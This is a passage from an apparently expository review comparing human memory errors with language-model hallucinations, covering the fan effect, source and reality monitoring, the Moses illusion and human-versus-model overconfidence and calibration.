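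A similar pattern of errors doesn't imply a similar cause. In ACT-R, a leading theory of human memory, the strength of the link from a cue to a fact is

*S* − ln(fan).

The link therefore weakens by ln 20 ≈ 3 as the fan rises from 1 to 20, so studied facts should become harder to recognise. But Cao and colleagues found the opposite in GPT-4.1. The average natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" over "no" rose from 6.6 to 8.3 for studied pairs. For recombined pairs it rose from −4.7 to about 0, where the two answers are equally likely. This fits a different family of theories, in which a test item seems more familiar the more its parts match everything studied.

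This result is the most relevant of these tests' findings to confident wrong attributions. Accepting a recombined pair is like crediting Charlotte Brontë with *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall*, which falsely links a real author to a real book. The result is also evidence against assuming that a model will make good use of an exact record. GPT-4.1 had the studied pairs in its prompt throughout, yet it accepted about half of the recombined pairs at the highest fan. False acceptances also rose as the text grew longer, from 12.7% at the start of the test to 64.9% at the end.

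The fan effect may also extend to facts learned in training. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) found it in token probabilities both when the prompt determined the fan and when the pretraining data did, as reported in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*. Barman and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B answered all PopQA questions correctly when a Wikipedia sample contained fewer than 50 closely related texts, but only 11% when it contained more than 1,000. A perfect score from such a small model on a test full of obscure subjects suggests that the first group contained very few questions. The groups probably also differed in other ways.

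### Judging who supplied a word

Psychologists test reality monitoring, the ability to tell what was perceived from what was imagined, by having people read some words and make up others. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted this test for six models with 12 billion or more parameters. For some word pairs, the user supplied both words and the model repeated the second. For others, the model made up the second word. The model then had to identify whether the second word came from the user or from itself.

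When the source question came directly after the word pair, all six models correctly identified all of their own words. They made more errors on the user's words, mainly when they had not copied the word correctly. In a second experiment, the models completed a whole block of pairs before answering any source questions. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76.3% of the user's words but only 38.5% of their own, when guessing would give 50%.

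A simplified multinomial model separates memory from guessing here. Let *d* be the probability of remembering the source, equal for both kinds of word, and *a* the probability of guessing "user" otherwise. Then

*d* + (1 − *d*)*a* = 0.763 and *d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *a*) = 0.385.

Adding the equations gives 1 + *d* = 1.148, so *d* is about 0.15 and *a* about 0.72. The models rarely identified the source and usually guessed that it was the user. People show a bias in the same direction on word pairs, often reporting imagined words as ones they perceived. With feedback after each answer, accuracy was about 57% for both kinds of word, which gives a *d* of 0.13 and an *a* of 0.50. On this reading, feedback removed the bias without improving source memory. However, these figures are averages over very different models, and one, Gemma 3 12B, began systematically reversing its answers when it received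 feedback.

In the delayed test, the models' confidence did not reliably predict whether their answers were right once Ranjan and colleagues accounted for other factors. Abstaining on low-confidence answers would therefore have removed few errors.

This test is still not an adequate match for the human studies of source memory. Ranjan and colleagues used earlier human results only as a qualitative baseline, and the models chose between themselves and the user rather than among several outside sources. The words were also in the conversation, so the test doesn't measure how well a model identifies the source of something it learned in training. *Memory Traces* (2024) argues that language models preserve the origin of information poorly, but its evidence is preliminary and doesn't come from a matched experiment.

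### The Moses illusion

Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know that the Ark was Noah's. They notice the error more often when the wrong name is less similar to the right one. A question about when Charlotte Brontë published *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall* contains the same kind of error, since her sister Anne wrote the novel.

*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) describes a version of this test given to an early ChatGPT and an open model called Vicuna. One question was which comic strip features Snoopy, with versions that correctly called him a dog, wrongly called him a cat or, less plausibly, called him a mouse. The models were told to reply "wrong" if they noticed an error. Like people, ChatGPT tended to overlook errors close in meaning to the right word, but Vicuna did not.

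These results are too old to apply to current models. According to *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023), such errors had already disappeared in GPT-4. *HLB* (2024), a benchmark that compares models with human participants, includes the Moses question. That question is now so famous that a correct reply may only show that the model has seen it before. None of these three studies meets all the requirements of an adequate test, which would use new questions, vary how close the wrong name is to the right one, and give the same questions to people and to models from 2026.

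*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* takes the term "semantic illusions" from this research but uses it more broadly, since the question need not contain anything false.

### Confidence on the same questions

People are overconfident too, but they were less overconfident than models of similar accuracy on the same questions. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), participants recruited online each answered ten questions from a set of 2,000 and got 66% right. They put their chance of being right at 50:50 for nearly 35% of their answers, which models did much less often.

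The difference depended on how sure people were. When they said they were 100% sure, they were about as overconfident as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. But their accuracy fell by only about half a point for each point that their confidence dropped, so the gap between their confidence and accuracy narrowed as they became less certain, which did not happen with the models. People's advantage in abstention is therefore smallest when the error penalty is high, because only the most confident answers then pass the threshold.

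The 2025 review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* cites a 2024 study by Cash and colleagues in which people and models did the same task. Both were overconfident, and their confidence ratings were about equally good at separating right from wrong answers. Models can match people on this kind of discrimination and still be worse calibrated.

A model and a person can also get similar scores by using different kinds of knowledge. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), GPT-4o stated lower confidence when told to answer as a layman than when told to answer as an expert, regardless of how well it performed. Its stated confidence therefore partly reflected how a layman or an expert might talk.

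*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tests whether the confidence of 20 frontier models reflects their own particular abilities, using six benchmarks. On factual questions, a single factor explained most of the variation in confidence, which means confidence was largely high or low on the same questions across models. When two models differed in confidence, the researchers found no significant evidence that this reflected a difference in performance. A model can score well on discrimination by recognising hard questions, without any information about what it can itself recall. People are thought to have privileged access to their own thoughts, but no human participants took this test, so it can't show how much better they would do.

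### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

The strongest parallel is between a person's report criterion and a model's threshold. People and models both tend to answer when their confidence is high enough, and both fail when that confidence is misleading. On Koriat and Goldsmith's deceptive questions, when a right and a wrong answer differed in confidence, the right one had the higher confidence only about 63% of the time. For the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues studied, token probability did no better than chance at distinguishing them from correct answers.

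But the students became more cautious when the penalty rose, whereas the models in Moon's experiments did not abstain more at a higher stated threshold. Other models did adjust to the threshold when the prompt broke the decision into steps, so the difference doesn't hold for every model.

People who guess from expectation and language models that answer from a learned association can make similar errors. A person might credit a half-remembered line to the better-known Brontë, and a model might infer a birthplace from a surname. The multinomial model treats memory and guessing as separate steps in people. In a language model, a learned association and a specific fact both affect the same next-token probabilities, so there may be no separate guessing step. The values of *d* and *a* calculated for Ranjan's models describe their replies but don't establish that the models have separate memory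 and guessing steps.

In both false fame and the familiar-name signals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a name's familiarity substitutes for missing knowledge. But in false fame, people misjudge whether a name is famous, while Haiku correctly treated Andrej Karpathy's name as well known and gave a wrong answer about what he had written. The feeling of knowing, which familiar words in a question can strengthen, is a closer parallel. Researchers could test the effect of familiarity directly by training a model further on texts that mention certain names but give no facts about them, then checking whether it declines fewer questions about those people.

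The analogy between people and models is weakest for the memories themselves. A person's memory of a word list combines the general idea with a few details of the occasion. A language model has the words in its prompt, where attention can often retrieve them exactly, and the associations between them in its weights. Word-list tests mostly measure retrieval from the prompt. Barman and colleagues used the test to represent memory in the weights, but they also put the list in the prompt. Rejecting lures (related words that were not on the list) under these conditions is poor evidence that a model will attribute books correctly from what it learned in training. A test closer to that task would spread the associated words across training documents and later ask the model, without showing it the documents, whether the lure had appeared in them.

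Training also leaves a model with no memory of reading any particular text. Maya, who thinks she read about the lost Brontë letter in the newspaper, might correct herself if someone mentions her friend and she remembers the restaurant where she heard the story. A model that credits the story to the wrong newspaper can't check its answer against a memory of reading the article.
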